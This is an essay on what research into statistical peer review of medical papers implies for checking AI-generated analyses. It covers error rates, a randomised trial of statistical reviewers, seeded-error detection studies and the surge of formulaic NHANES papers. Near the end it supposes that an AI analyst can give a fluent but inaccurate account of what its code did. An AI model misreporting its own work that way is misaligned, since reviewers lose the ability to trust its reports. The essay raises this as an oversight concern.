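# What decades of statistical peer review teach about overseeing AI-generated analysis

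## Background: statistical review and AI-generated analysis

In statistical review, someone with expertise in statistics or research methods examines a research paper's design, analysis, numbers and conclusions. Some medical journals have used it since the 1960s to supplement ordinary peer review, in which researchers from the paper's field read a manuscript before publication and advise the editor on whether to accept it and what to change. These generalist reviewers know the subject, such as liver disease, but may know little about statistics, while statistical reviewers often know little about the subject.

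AI systems now plan, code, run and write up data analyses, and whoever is responsible for the result has to decide who checks it and how closely. Medical journals have faced a similar problem for sixty years, with far more analyses than people competent to check them. Researchers have measured the effects of some of the remedies the journals tried.

### An analysis as a chain of steps

*Statistical reviewing for medical journals* (Altman, 1998), a survey of the reviewer's job by an experienced statistical reviewer, gives a small example. In 1993 Sung and colleagues published a trial in *The Lancet* on patients with acute variceal haemorrhage, which is bleeding from swollen veins, usually in the gullet. Some patients received an infusion of the drug octreotide, and the others had emergency sclerotherapy, in which a doctor injects the veins to seal them.

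The analysis of such a trial has seven steps: question, design, analysis plan, data preparation, model, numbers and written conclusion. The question was whether the drug controls bleeding as often as the injection does. The design was a randomised trial, meaning that chance decided who got which treatment, so the two groups should differ in other respects only by luck. An analysis plan fixes the outcomes, data rules and statistical models before anyone knows the results. In a trial like this one, it would state, for example, how many hours without bleeding count as control. Data preparation turns ward records into one row per patient, and somebody has to decide how to handle a patient who died on the first night or whose chart is incomplete. The model can be very simple, here a comparison of two percentages. It produces the numbers, which someone then puts into words.

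Doctors controlled the bleeding in 84% of the octreotide group and 90% of the sclerotherapy group, with a p-value of 0.55. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments worked equally well, so chance alone would produce a gap of six points or more in over half of such trials. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A small trial can give a high p-value even when a fairly large difference exists, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to take a high p-value as evidence of no difference.

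A confidence interval is more useful here. It is a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, and researchers usually compute it so that, over many studies, 95% of such intervals would include the true value. For two percentages the usual approximation is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂). With 50 patients in each group that is 6.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from −7 to 19. Octreotide might control bleeding in 7 more patients per hundred than sclerotherapy does, or in 19 fewer. Sung and colleagues printed 0 to 19, which Altman corrected. (An attentive reader could have suspected the error without any data, since an interval that ends at zero goes with a p-value of about 0.05, nowhere near 0.55.)

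The wrong interval was a less serious error than the conclusion Sung and colleagues drew, that the two treatments were "equally effective". Their data were compatible with octreotide being much worse, and a reviewer who corrected only the interval would have left that conclusion in place. The trial was also too small for the question. They had calculated that they would need 900 patients per group for reasonable power (the chance of detecting a difference that really exists) if the true rates were 85% and 90%. They could not get close to that number, so they "arbitrarily" set a target of 100 patients in total. With 50 patients per group, the power is about 12%.

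### Why journals brought in statisticians

Medical papers became harder to check in the second half of the twentieth century. Between 1952 and 1982, the share of papers in the journal *Pediatrics* that went beyond descriptive statistics quadrupled, and by 1982 a reader who knew only the simple methods could follow about half of the research papers. Altman said the errors that came with this change arose because people with an inadequate understanding of statistics did most of the analyses, and their peer reviewers generally knew no more than they did.

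To show the scale of the problem, Altman tabulated 13 reviews of published papers, each giving the number of papers its reviewers judged statistically acceptable.

| Year of review | Papers | Journals | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 295 | 10 | 28% |
| 1977 | 77 | 1 | 48% |
| 1979 | 139 | 1 | 55% |
| 1980 | 79 | 2 | 39% |
| 1982 | 74 | 1 | 34% |
| 1982 | 114 | 1 | 28% |
| 1983 | 86 | 4 | 10% |
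| 1985 | 243 | 2 | 15% |
| 1985 | 120 | 4 | under 40% |
| 1988 | 28 | 1 | 61% |
| 1988 | 103 | 1 | 34% |
| 1995 | 164 | 1 | 60% |
| 1996 | 145 | 1 | 30% |

Altman advised against averaging the last column. The reviews differed in scope and in what counted as an error, so the spread from 10% to 61% may reflect the reviewers' strictness as much as the journals' quality. The 61% comes from only 28 papers, so its confidence interval is roughly 43% to 79%. The size of the 1966 review is also uncertain, because Altman's table gives 295 papers and his text gives 149. Few of the reviews looked at design, except in clinical trials, although Altman thought design errors were the most likely to invalidate a study. Despite these caveats, the rough picture holds. More than half of the papers passed in only three of the 13 reviews, and the later results look no better than the earlier ones.

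Those papers had been published, but Altman also kept his checklists for 100 consecutive submissions, excluding controlled trials, that he reviewed for the *British Medical Journal* between 1991 and 1993. He judged four acceptable as they stood, 89 potentially acceptable, and one impossible to fix. This fits his account of the reviewer's job as mostly repairing papers, with the decision to reject left to the editor.

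Statistical reviewers are not always statisticians by title. Hardwicke and Goodman (2020), in *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts*, surveyed editors in 2017 and got usable answers from 107 journals. Of the 71 that sent more than a tenth of their papers to statistical review, 86% reported that most or all of their statistical reviewers had doctoral training in a quantitative field, including epidemiology or informatics. Across all 107 journals, 23% used statistical review for every research article and 34% rarely or never used it. Fewer than a third of the journals approached gave usable answers, and the survey targeted high-impact journals, so statistical review is probably less common in medical publishing as a whole.

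### Cheap analysis and the NHANES papers

An AI analyst is an AI system that plans, codes, runs or writes up a data analysis. In medical research, a researcher might give a language model a dataset and ask which test to use and whether the data meet its assumptions. *Prompt engineering for accurate statistical reasoning with large language models* (2025) tested models that are now old on this kind of task and found failures when the instructions were minimal. A researcher with a hypothesis from outside their own field might also have a model write the code that queries a large public database. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice as quick and risky, because it may involve nobody who knows the subject. The same model can then draft the paper.

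Nobody has directly measured how common AI-generated analysis is, but there are estimates for AI-assisted writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained an excess of words typical of language models. A Chinese-language news report on the study, 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, gives 78% for discussion sections and 58% for results sections, where the analysis is reported. These figures are based on wording, so they cannot distinguish text that a model wrote from text whose grammar it polished, and they do not show who or what ran the analysis.

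The best-documented sign that analyses are being produced faster than they can be reviewed is a surge of papers based on one American survey. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests on about 10,000 people per two-year cycle. Anyone can download the data, and free software packages fetch and prepare them. Researchers can then write a paper by choosing one predictor and one disease and running a standard regression. With hundreds of variables available, there are tens of thousands of possible pairs.

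Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers of exactly this form and found 341 in 147 journals, whose checks they had all passed. About four appeared per year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Depression was the most frequently studied disease, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant link to a different predictor or a slightly different version of one. If a single team had tested 28 predictors, a statistical reviewer would have asked for a correction, because at the 0.05 threshold one test in twenty comes out significant when there is no real link. Suchak and colleagues applied a correction afterwards, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by 28 × (1 +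 ½ + … + 1/28), or about 110, and divides by its rank. The link between depression and muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and ranked 15th, so its corrected value was 0.008 × 110 / 15, or 0.059, which is not significant. After correction, 13 of the 28 findings were still significant.

That does not make the other 15 false. The method is strict because it is designed to hold up however the tests depend on each other. But counting only 28 tests is generous, since it assumes that nobody tried another predictor, found nothing and left it unreported. Each manuscript could look sound on its own. The fault lay in the collection, and a reviewer of one paper did not see the other 27.

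Sometimes a better analysis existed. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers linking low vitamin D to depression, and a fourth, more careful one in which the link disappeared once the model included diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, and the more careful one had two.

Later counts confirm the growth. Maupin and colleagues looked for NHANES papers that repeated the same predictor and outcome in essentially the same population, and found 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) covered 36 health datasets. For nine of them, including NHANES, the number of papers had departed from its earlier trend. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than the trend up to 2022 predicted.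 NHANES papers had increased 2.4-fold since 2022. The 11,577 figure is not a count of bad papers, since some datasets had also released new material.

None of these studies measured AI use in the papers they counted. The evidence for it is the timing, the formulaic titles and methods, and a demonstration in which Maupin and colleagues had chatbots rewrite published NHANES papers into three "new" ones. Each took about two hours, and a leading plagiarism checker raised no warning. The timing does not fit the first jump in papers, however. The count of Suchak and colleagues rose from about four a year to 33 in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only in late November of that year, so authors must have written nearly all of those papers without it. The ready-made software packages and the paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced manuscripts, are likelier causes of that jump. AI assistance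 probably explains part of what followed. Spick and colleagues concede that an outsider cannot tell a paper mill's coordinated output from that of many individuals who each have a chatbot.

Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, observe that open data, automated workflows and generative AI have removed most of what used to slow down producing a paper. Reviewing has not sped up comparably, and Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, note reports of mass-produced manuscripts overwhelming the process at some journals. In response, PLOS and Frontiers stopped considering studies based on NHANES alone, according to Ide and Nakayama (2026) in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*. Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 simple manuscripts based on public data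 in one year, over 3,000 of them using NHANES, as 康 (2026) reports in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*. A rule like this is easy to apply, but it also excludes the occasional good paper that uses only NHANES.

### Checking steps and checking outcomes

There are two ways to check an analysis, whether a person or an AI produced it. Step-level verification checks each step, so that errors are found where they occur. For the octreotide trial, a checker would compare the number of patients with the 900 per group needed to answer the question, recompute the interval, and then check whether the conclusion follows from it. An outcome-level check looks only at the final result, for instance by comparing it with a known correct answer.

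The two kinds of check can disagree. If octreotide and sclerotherapy really are equally effective, the trial passes an outcome-level check even though it gave nobody good reason to believe its conclusion. A flawless trial can also fail that check by chance. Outcome-level checks also need a known answer to compare with. People who build tests for AI analysts can supply one, but in real research there usually isn't one, because the purpose of the study is to find it.

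Statistical review in medicine is closer to step-level verification, though the reviewer normally reads only a description of the steps. Altman pointed out that many errors in the more complex methods cannot be detected in a published paper. Sloppy presentation, such as p-values of 0.0000 copied from a printout, gave him an indirect clue because it often went with serious errors elsewhere. That clue is probably less useful now. 康 quotes the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik as saying that AI-generated studies were once recognizable by their invented references but can now look flawless on the surface.

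The main limit of any comparison between medical journals and AI oversight is that most studies of statistical review measured the quality of reports, not whether the findings were true. In 1998 Altman knew of only two studies with direct evidence of how statistical reviewers affect papers, and both scored manuscripts as acceptable or not. Hardwicke and Goodman describe the later evidence, which includes trials of adding a statistician, as showing an improvement in manuscript quality. If a reviewer had made Sung and colleagues correct their interval and write that the trial was too small to settle the matter, the octreotide paper would have become acceptable and doctors would not have been falsely reassured, but they still would not have known which treatment works better. So an improvement in the medical studies is evidence that similar review could make AI-generated analyses more complete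 and more accurate about their uncertainty, but much weaker evidence that fewer of the findings would be wrong.

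## Choosing the reviewer: what a statistical specialist adds

Around 1990, an editor at the *British Medical Journal* read every submission, and just over half went on to a referee from the field. A statistician then looked at the papers that still seemed clinically interesting, as Smith (1990) describes in *Journalology*. Most of the evidence on statistical review comes from arrangements like this, so it shows what a statistician adds after readers who know the subject have reviewed a paper, and is of little use for judging how well statisticians review alone.

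### How a statistical reviewer works

Altman divided statistical review into design, methods of analysis, presentation and interpretation. A statistician needs little from a paper's introduction except the aims. The methods section should describe the design and analysis, the results section should give the numbers, the discussion should interpret them, and the abstract should summarize everything honestly. Altman added that in practice almost any information can appear in any section, and that some abstracts contain results that the rest of the paper omits or contradicts.

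The reviewer's report goes mainly to the editor but also to the authors. Altman preferred many short comments to long paragraphs, each with a page reference. If the reviewer numbers them, the editor can ask the authors to answer each one, which makes the revised paper much easier to check. Reviewers should also rank their criticisms, because editors and authors usually can't tell which ones matter, and should separate definite errors from cases where they would merely prefer another method. Altman wanted them to explain how to improve an analysis as well as what was wrong with it, in words a doctor would understand. ("Heteroscedasticity" was on his list of words to avoid.)

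For the octreotide trial, the reviewer's first comment might be that a non-significant difference among 100 patients cannot support the claim that the treatments are equally effective, with a suggested rewording. The second would give the corrected confidence interval. Both comments address definite errors, but the wrong conclusion comes first because a doctor might act on it. If the paper did not explain how the trial counted patients who died before anyone could judge the bleeding, the reviewer would ask in the third comment. The last comment would be that a graph would be clearer than a table, marked as a preference that the authors could ignore.

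One of the main reasons for the reviewer to see the revised paper is to check the authors' answers to requests for missing information. These answers quite often reveal new problems, and occasionally a fatal one, so a reviewer who reads only the first version may never see the worst fault. Altman thought omissions were generally harder to spot than errors, and he recommended checklists partly as a memory aid.

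Current advice is similar. *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal* (Bennett, Leary and colleagues, 2026) summarises a British workshop held in January 2025, where 70% of registrants had never written a statistical review. The speakers told them to read the whole manuscript before writing anything, and to judge whether it was not misleading, salvageable with major changes, or so flawed that the results were unreliable. The reviewer's report should then open with a short summary, to show the editor that the reviewer has understood the paper, and then list major and minor issues separately. A major issue is anything in the design, analysis or interpretation that has led to an unsafe conclusion.

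The workshop also gave more specific instructions for clinical trials. The reviewer should compare the methods with the published protocol, look for an analysis plan written beforehand, and check that the number of participants stays consistent throughout the paper. In observational studies, the reviewer should check whether the results include analyses that the methods section didn't mention, or omit ones that it promised.

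The workshop's scheme lets reviewers recommend rejection, while Altman thought that decision was generally not the reviewer's and used a covering letter to the editor when he felt strongly. Their advice on competence is similar. Altman told reviewers to return papers they could not confidently judge, and Bennett and colleagues tell them to read up on the methods and then admit what they still do not understand. One early-career statistician's first review was of a paper that used boosted logistic regression, propensity scores and nearest-neighbour matching, none of which the reviewer had used. The reviewer studied the methods and, with the editor's permission, asked a more experienced colleague to look at the paper too.

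The workshop also warned reviewers against rewriting the paper or redoing the analysis, which keeps the workload manageable. A reviewer who follows this advice can judge whether the method suits the question and whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other, but has to trust that the authors' code did what the paper describes.

### Before-and-after studies

The earliest evidence that this kind of review works comes from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*). Schor and Karten (1966) set out to measure the effect of doing research without statistical advice and to propose a programme to correct it. In Altman's account, they judged 28% of papers from ten journals statistically acceptable, 68% in need of revision, and 5% beyond saving. Altman gives two sample sizes, 149 and 295, but only 149 fits these percentages. A split of 41, 101 and 7 papers produces them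 after rounding, and no split of 295 does. The larger number may include papers with no analysis to judge.

After *JAMA* introduced statistical review, Schor and Karten repeated the exercise on a smaller sample and found 74% of papers acceptable. The earlier figure of 28% covered ten journals, so comparing the two somewhat exaggerates the gain. Altman (1981) gives *JAMA*'s own earlier share as one-third in *Statistics and ethics in medical research VIII*. A before-and-after study at another journal found a rise from 35% to 70%.

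These are large changes, but "acceptable" was a matter of judgement, and the people judging had proposed the programme themselves. There was also no comparison with journals that had made no change.

The *British Medical Journal* produced more detailed evidence, some of it less encouraging. In *Is the statistical assessment of papers submitted to the "British Medical Journal" effective?*, Gardner, Altman and colleagues (1983) followed 200 submissions that a subject referee had already seen. Statistical criticism led directly or indirectly to the rejection of 73 (37%), and the statistician had identified serious problems in 53 of those. The statistician therefore often changed the outcome for papers that a subject referee had already read, though the referees had not necessarily approved all 73, because the study included papers whatever the referee thought of them.

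Gardner and colleagues also compared 12 published papers in detail, six that a statistician had assessed and six that had gone without. They found little evidence that the assessed papers were better. This sounds damaging, but six against six is a tiny comparison. If one simply counted acceptable papers on each side, nothing short of five against none or six against one would be statistically significant. Had review raised the acceptable share from 35% to 75%, which is about what happened at *JAMA*, a comparison of this size would have had roughly an 8% chance of showing it. (Altman was a co-author of this study, but left it out when he listed the direct evidence in 1998.)

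Gardner and Bond tried a different design in 1990, comparing the submitted and published versions of the same 45 papers from the first half of 1988. Smith reports that, using the journal's own statistical checklists, they judged five papers (11%) acceptable as submitted and 38 (84%) acceptable as published. All 45 were eventually published, so rejecting bad papers cannot explain the improvement. Seven were still unacceptable in print, four of them because nobody had dealt adequately with the statistician's criticisms.

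Gardner and Bond could not establish how much of the improvement the statistician had caused, because subject referees and editors also asked for changes. Papers also improve statistically, or at least gain statistical content, without a specialist. Garcia-Costa, Forte and colleagues (2022), in *Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts?*, examined 27,467 submissions to four Royal Society journals and found that statistical content increased during peer review, whether manuscripts started with a lot or a little. More statistical content does not necessarily mean better statistics, but the finding shows why a before-and-after comparison needs a control group.

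### The randomised trial at *Medicina Clínica*

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) ran a randomised trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish weekly, and reported it in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*. The journal received 327 original research manuscripts between May 2004 and March 2005, and its editors rejected 196 straight away. Two more dropped out, one through an administrative error and one because its authors refused to take part. The researchers randomised the other 129.

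The trial used a 2×2 design to test two measures, adding a statistical reviewer and sending clinical reviewers a letter that suggested a reporting checklist. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers and was assigned one of the measures, both, or neither. The trial could therefore measure the statistician's effect by comparing the half of the papers that had a statistical reviewer with the half that did not, whether or not the checklist was suggested.

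Two raters scored each manuscript before and after peer review, without being told which group it was in. They rated 36 items from 1 to 5, for a total of 36 to 180. The items included whether the paper explained its sample size, described its statistical methods, gave confidence intervals and discussed its limitations. The average submission scored 84.5, or a little over 2 points per item.

The main analysis excluded 14 of the 129 manuscripts because their authors missed the revision deadline, leaving 115. Scores rose by 4.5 and 4.7 points in the two groups without a statistician and by 9.1 and 11.3 in the two with one. Cobo and colleagues estimated that the statistician added 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7) and that suggesting a checklist added 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1).

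Those intervals look too narrow. The paper gives the standard deviation of the changes as 6.4 points. With 55 papers in the statistician groups and 60 in the others, the standard error of the difference is 6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60), or about 1.2. A 95% interval should extend 1.96 standard errors to each side, which for the statistician's effect is from about 3.2 to 7.8, but the printed interval extends only one. A secondary analysis in the same paper gives 5.9 points with an interval from 3.4 to 8.5, which is about the expected width. The corrected interval for the statistician's effect is still well above zero. The correction matters more for the checklist, whose interval becomes −1.4 to 3.2 and now includes effects more than half the size of the statistician's. The trial also tested only the suggestion of a checklist, and nobody recorded whether the reviewers used it.

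### How large is 5.5 points?

Initial scores had a standard deviation of 19.1, so a gain of 5.5 points is about 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a paper from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The improvement is modest, and the average paper with a statistical reviewer still ended at about 94 points out of 180.

In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) combined the randomised trials of adding a statistician and found a figure twice as large, a standardised mean difference of 0.58 (interval 0.19 to 0.98). This measure divides the difference between groups by a standard deviation, so researchers can combine trials that used different scales.

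The two analyses cover different papers. Bruce and colleagues used only two of Cobo's four groups (62 papers), one with a statistician and one without, where nobody had suggested a checklist. They added 43 papers from an earlier trial by Arnau and colleagues at the same journal. But the difference between those two Cobo groups was smaller, about 4.5 points, so choosing them cannot explain a larger result. The larger result probably comes from the standard deviation Bruce and colleagues divided by.

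| Comparison in Cobo's trial | Difference in points | Divided by the spread of initial scores (19.1) | Divided by the spread of changes (6.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers with a statistician against all without | 5.5 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Statistician only against neither measure | about 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Papers differed much more from each other than they changed during review, so the same gain looks about three times as large when divided by the spread of changes as when divided by the spread between papers. Bruce and colleagues describe their outcome as the quality of the final manuscript, which suggests they used the larger divisor, the spread between papers. But their pooled effect of 0.58 fits the smaller divisor better. With the larger divisor, Cobo's trial would have an effect of 0.24, and Arnau's would need an effect above 1 to bring the average up to 0.58. Trials that far apart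 would have produced a high inconsistency score, but Bruce and colleagues report 0%. With the smaller divisor, Cobo's trial would have an effect of 0.70, and Arnau's would need only about 0.4.

So 0.58 is mostly the same modest gain expressed on a different scale, not evidence that statisticians improve papers twice as much as Cobo's trial found. Pooling the trials also adds little independent evidence. The same team ran both at the same journal, and Arnau and colleagues analysed only 43 of the 82 manuscripts they randomised.

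### How far to trust the result

The study's main weakness as a guide to who should review an analysis is that the statistician was always an extra reviewer. Control papers had two reviewers, and papers with a statistician had three. Cobo and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could come from the additional review as well as from the expertise. A fair test of expertise would have given the control papers a third clinical reviewer.

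A statistician significantly improved 10 of the 36 individual items, where chance alone would produce about two. The largest gains were in the description of quantitative methods (0.50 points), clear reporting of results (0.49), study design (0.41) and the reporting of multiple measures (0.38). These results offer some indirect evidence that statistical expertise mattered, although organisation and style also improved, and any careful third reader might have helped with those.

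Some of the items that did not clearly improve are more worrying, including confidence intervals, study limitations, and the strength and tone of the conclusions, which all started at about 2 points or below. The trial was too small to rule out an effect of statisticians on any one of these, but it gives no good evidence that they fix conclusions stronger than the data, the kind of fault that mattered most in the octreotide paper.

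The outcome also limits what the trial can show, because the scale measures how well a paper describes its research, not how good the research is. That is how the score for design could rise after the study was over, when the authors could improve only their description of the design.

Both raters co-authored the trial, so they knew what it was testing. They could tell which version of a paper was the revised one, and they guessed correctly 61% of the time whether a statistician had seen it. The interval around that figure, 49% to 72%, includes chance, and a real improvement in the statistics would itself have given them a clue. But Vilaró and colleagues (2019), from the same research group, later conceded in *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations* that the raters may have favoured papers they thought had received extra review, and that the missing manuscripts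 may have biased the estimate.

They therefore counted the citations each paper had received by the end of 2016, an outcome no rater could influence. Papers that received both a methodologist's attention and reporting guidelines had 43% more citations than papers that received neither, with an interval from 3% to 98%. Most of the weight in this estimate comes from a later trial at the same journal, and Vilaró and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Citations also measure attention, which wrong papers can attract too.

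The trial's 14 missing manuscripts are a smaller concern, because they had started with scores similar to the rest and the result held when the researchers filled in the missing scores in different ways. The setting matters more, because *Medicina Clínica* was a journal of modest standing, where papers may have had more room to improve than at *The Lancet*. However, only three of the 115 papers reported randomised trials, and the rest were mostly observational studies. That makes the sample more relevant to AI-generated analysis of existing data than a set of clinical trials would be.

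### What specialists and generalists comment on

Cobo and colleagues did not examine what the statistical reviewers wrote, but *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review* (Day, Schriger and colleagues, 2002) did so at another journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. From 1997 the journal sent every original research article to one of two methodology reviewers as well as to its regular reviewers. Day and colleagues developed a list of 99 kinds of comment and used it to classify the comments in 125 methodology reviews and 68 regular reviews.

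| Reviewer | Reviews | Most frequent comments | Next most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodologist A | 65 | Presentation of results, 33% | Methods, 17% |
| Methodologist B | 60 | Presentation of results, 28% | Statistical methods, 16% |
| Regular reviewers | 68 | Matters outside methods and statistics, 45% | Presentation of results, 18% |

Most of the regular reviewers did not know that a methodologist would also read the paper, so their comments probably show what generalists notice when they believe that checking the statistics is also their job.

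When regular reviewers did comment on methods, they often contradicted the methodologist. Day and colleagues did not determine who was right, and the methodologist may not always have been, since an odd-looking way of grouping patients may have a good clinical reason. Either way, the editor of such a journal regularly has to choose between incompatible instructions on the same analysis or leave the choice to the authors. The two methodologists had similar profiles, but each article went to only one of them, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed about a given paper.

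A journal could train its generalists in methods instead of finding specialists, but the evidence for this is poor. Bruce and colleagues combined five comparisons of training with normal practice, covering 616 reviewers. The training included workshops, mentoring, editors' feedback and a self-study package, and it did not improve the quality of the reviews. Many reviewers dropped out of these trials and the results varied widely, so a better course might still work, but nobody had shown that one did.

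### Choosing a reviewer for an AI-generated analysis

The medical evidence supports adding someone who understands the statistical method to review alongside a subject expert. It gives no reason to replace the subject expert, because no group in Cobo's trial had a statistician alone. When an AI does the analysis, both kinds of expertise may be missing, because the researcher may be unable to judge either the regression or the meaning of its variables. A colleague from the same department is then an extra generalist, and neither the *Annals* comments nor the training trials suggest that extra generalists will concentrate on methods.

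Of the 39 statistical reviewers in Cobo's trial, 18 had degrees in medicine, biology or psychology, and the 39 had each written an average of only about five earlier reviews for the journal. The trial did not compare reviewers by background, so it does not show whether the 16 with statistics degrees did better. Familiarity with the method is probably a better criterion than a degree, if the reviewer can decline or ask for help. This matters more with an AI analyst, which can choose a technique that nobody on the team has used.

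In 1981 Altman advised against reserving the specialist for complicated work, because the papers that caused the most trouble were usually those with simple methods, where formal statistical review had seemed unnecessary. The NHANES papers are a good example, since each needs only a standard regression. Altman's way of saving effort was to send a paper to the statistician only once it looked otherwise acceptable. For AI-generated analysis, that would mean having the subject expert first discard questions that are not worth answering.

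Someone also has to settle disagreements between the two reviewers. At a journal the editor does this, but a company or research group that uses an AI analyst may have nobody in that role. Whoever runs the model can then give it both sets of comments and accept whatever compromise it produces. This is harder to do when the reviewers number their comments and mark definite errors, because each comment needs its own answer, which the specialist can check against the revised analysis.

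The comparison with medicine is weakest when a reviewer asks how the analyst handled incomplete records. Medical authors can answer from their notes or memory, and much of the gain in Cobo's trial came from fuller descriptions of this kind. An AI analyst can produce a fluent answer whether or not it matches what the code did. That answer would raise the score on a scale like Cobo's, and a reviewer who follows the usual advice not to redo the analysis could not tell whether it was accurate. A reviewer of AI-generated work should therefore ask for the lines of code that handled the incomplete records, and should be able to read them.

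## Knowing which errors reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers who know the method and read the whole paper still miss errors. Researchers have measured this by deliberately putting errors into papers and counting how many the reviewers reported. The counts need careful interpretation because people use "error" for anything from a fatal flaw to a misnamed test.

### Definite errors, judgement and poor reporting

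Altman sorted statistical criticisms into definite errors, matters of judgement and poor reporting.

Using the wrong unit of analysis is a definite error. Suppose researchers treat 100 patients, examine both legs of each, and analyse the 200 legs as if they belonged to 200 people. If a patient's two legs always fare alike, the standard error will be too small by a factor of √2, and a p-value reported as 0.05 should have been about 0.17. Altman quotes a wry comment on one trial with this error, which appeared to conclude that 22% of the patients but only 16% of the legs had died within a year.

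Comparing the p-values of two groups, instead of testing the difference between the groups, is another definite error. Imagine that patients on a drug improve by 5 points and patients on a placebo by 4, each with a standard error of 2.4. The p-values for the two improvements are 0.04 and 0.10, and the researchers conclude that the drug worked and the placebo did not. But the difference between the groups is 1 point with a standard error of 3.4, which gives a p-value of 0.77. Sung and colleagues also made a definite error when they concluded that the treatments in the octreotide trial were "equally effective", because they ignored the confidence interval when they interpreted a non-significant difference.

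Matters of judgement include whether a sample is large enough, whether enough people answered a survey, and whether the model should have included a possible confounder, meaning something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. In the NHANES papers on vitamin D and depression, diet was a plausible confounder. Competent statisticians can disagree about how many confounders a model needs to include.

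Poor reporting includes tables that do not add up, trial reports that omit how the researchers randomised patients, and invented names for methods, such as the "impaired t-test" Altman had seen in print. He thought a trained sub-editor could catch most of these errors.

Altman had some doubts about his own classes of error. One study compared patients with healthy controls, but the youngest control was as old as the average patient, and the two groups came from different regions. That looks like a definite error, but there is no exact point at which a difference between groups becomes one. Omissions can also matter more than they seem to, because a missing sentence may be the only visible sign that a trial is biased. Trials that do not report concealed allocation, which stops the person enrolling patients from knowing which treatment comes next, tend to find larger treatment effects.

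### What one statistician found in 100 papers

Altman kept checklists for 100 submissions to the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*). He judged 4% of them acceptable and 89% fixable, and found that 53% did not describe their methods adequately.

| Altman's question | Yes | Unclear | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the design appropriate? | 72 | 25 | 3 |
| Did the authors give a sample size calculation? | 0 | 0 | 63 |
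| Did they describe the methods adequately? | 47 | – | 53 |
| Were the analyses appropriate? | 41 | 37 | 22 |
| Was the statistical presentation satisfactory? | 14 | – | 86 |
| Were the conclusions justified? | 40 | 49 | 11 |

(The sample size row adds up to only 63 because Altman left out missing answers and papers to which the question did not apply.)

The "unclear" column is the most informative. Altman, an expert who read the papers closely, judged the analysis wrong in 22 and could not tell in another 37. He could not judge the conclusions in about half. The number of definite errors found in a set of reports is therefore a poor guide to how many analyses were wrong.

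Altman's remark about omissions matters partly because readers can see a wrong number on the page, but they notice a missing sentence only if they know it should be there. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Schroter, Glasziou and Heneghan, in *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?*, checked 51 consecutive trials that the *BMJ* published in 2006. In 57% of them, the description was too poor for a doctor to replicate the treatment. Reviewers and editors had missed most of the gaps, although authors fixed about two-thirds of those they were told about.

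### How a seeded-error study works

A seeded error is a mistake that researchers put into a paper to see whether reviewers find it. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published randomised trials. They chose trials about medical records and communication so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. They also removed the authors' names and changed the titles and any mention of the location.

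*BMJ* reviewers who agreed to take part received the first paper with the journal's standard guidance and had three weeks to review it. Two researchers separately counted the major errors each review mentioned, without knowing who had written it. Their counts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91.

Planting errors in a paper lets researchers calculate a detection rate, the share of those errors that reviewers report. An ordinary review can't give this rate because nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. But the rate depends on which errors the researchers choose, and it counts only the ones reviewers wrote down. Some may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper. The reviewers also knew it was a test, which could have made them more careful or less. A few found the original articles, realised that errors had been added, and looked harder.

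### Detection rates of about 30%

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported how many errors 607 reviewers detected. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

That small rise does not show that practice helps. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, against 2.67 for those who continued, so the later averages come from a better group. Two-thirds of the reviewers had also received some training in between. Individual reviewers varied a lot. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so finding either one or four major errors was quite ordinary.

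In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, but under 40% of the others did. Since roughly two-thirds recommended rejecting the first paper, about half of all reviewers probably caught the error there. Reviewers were particularly bad at spotting errors about a study's context, such as whether earlier research justified it.

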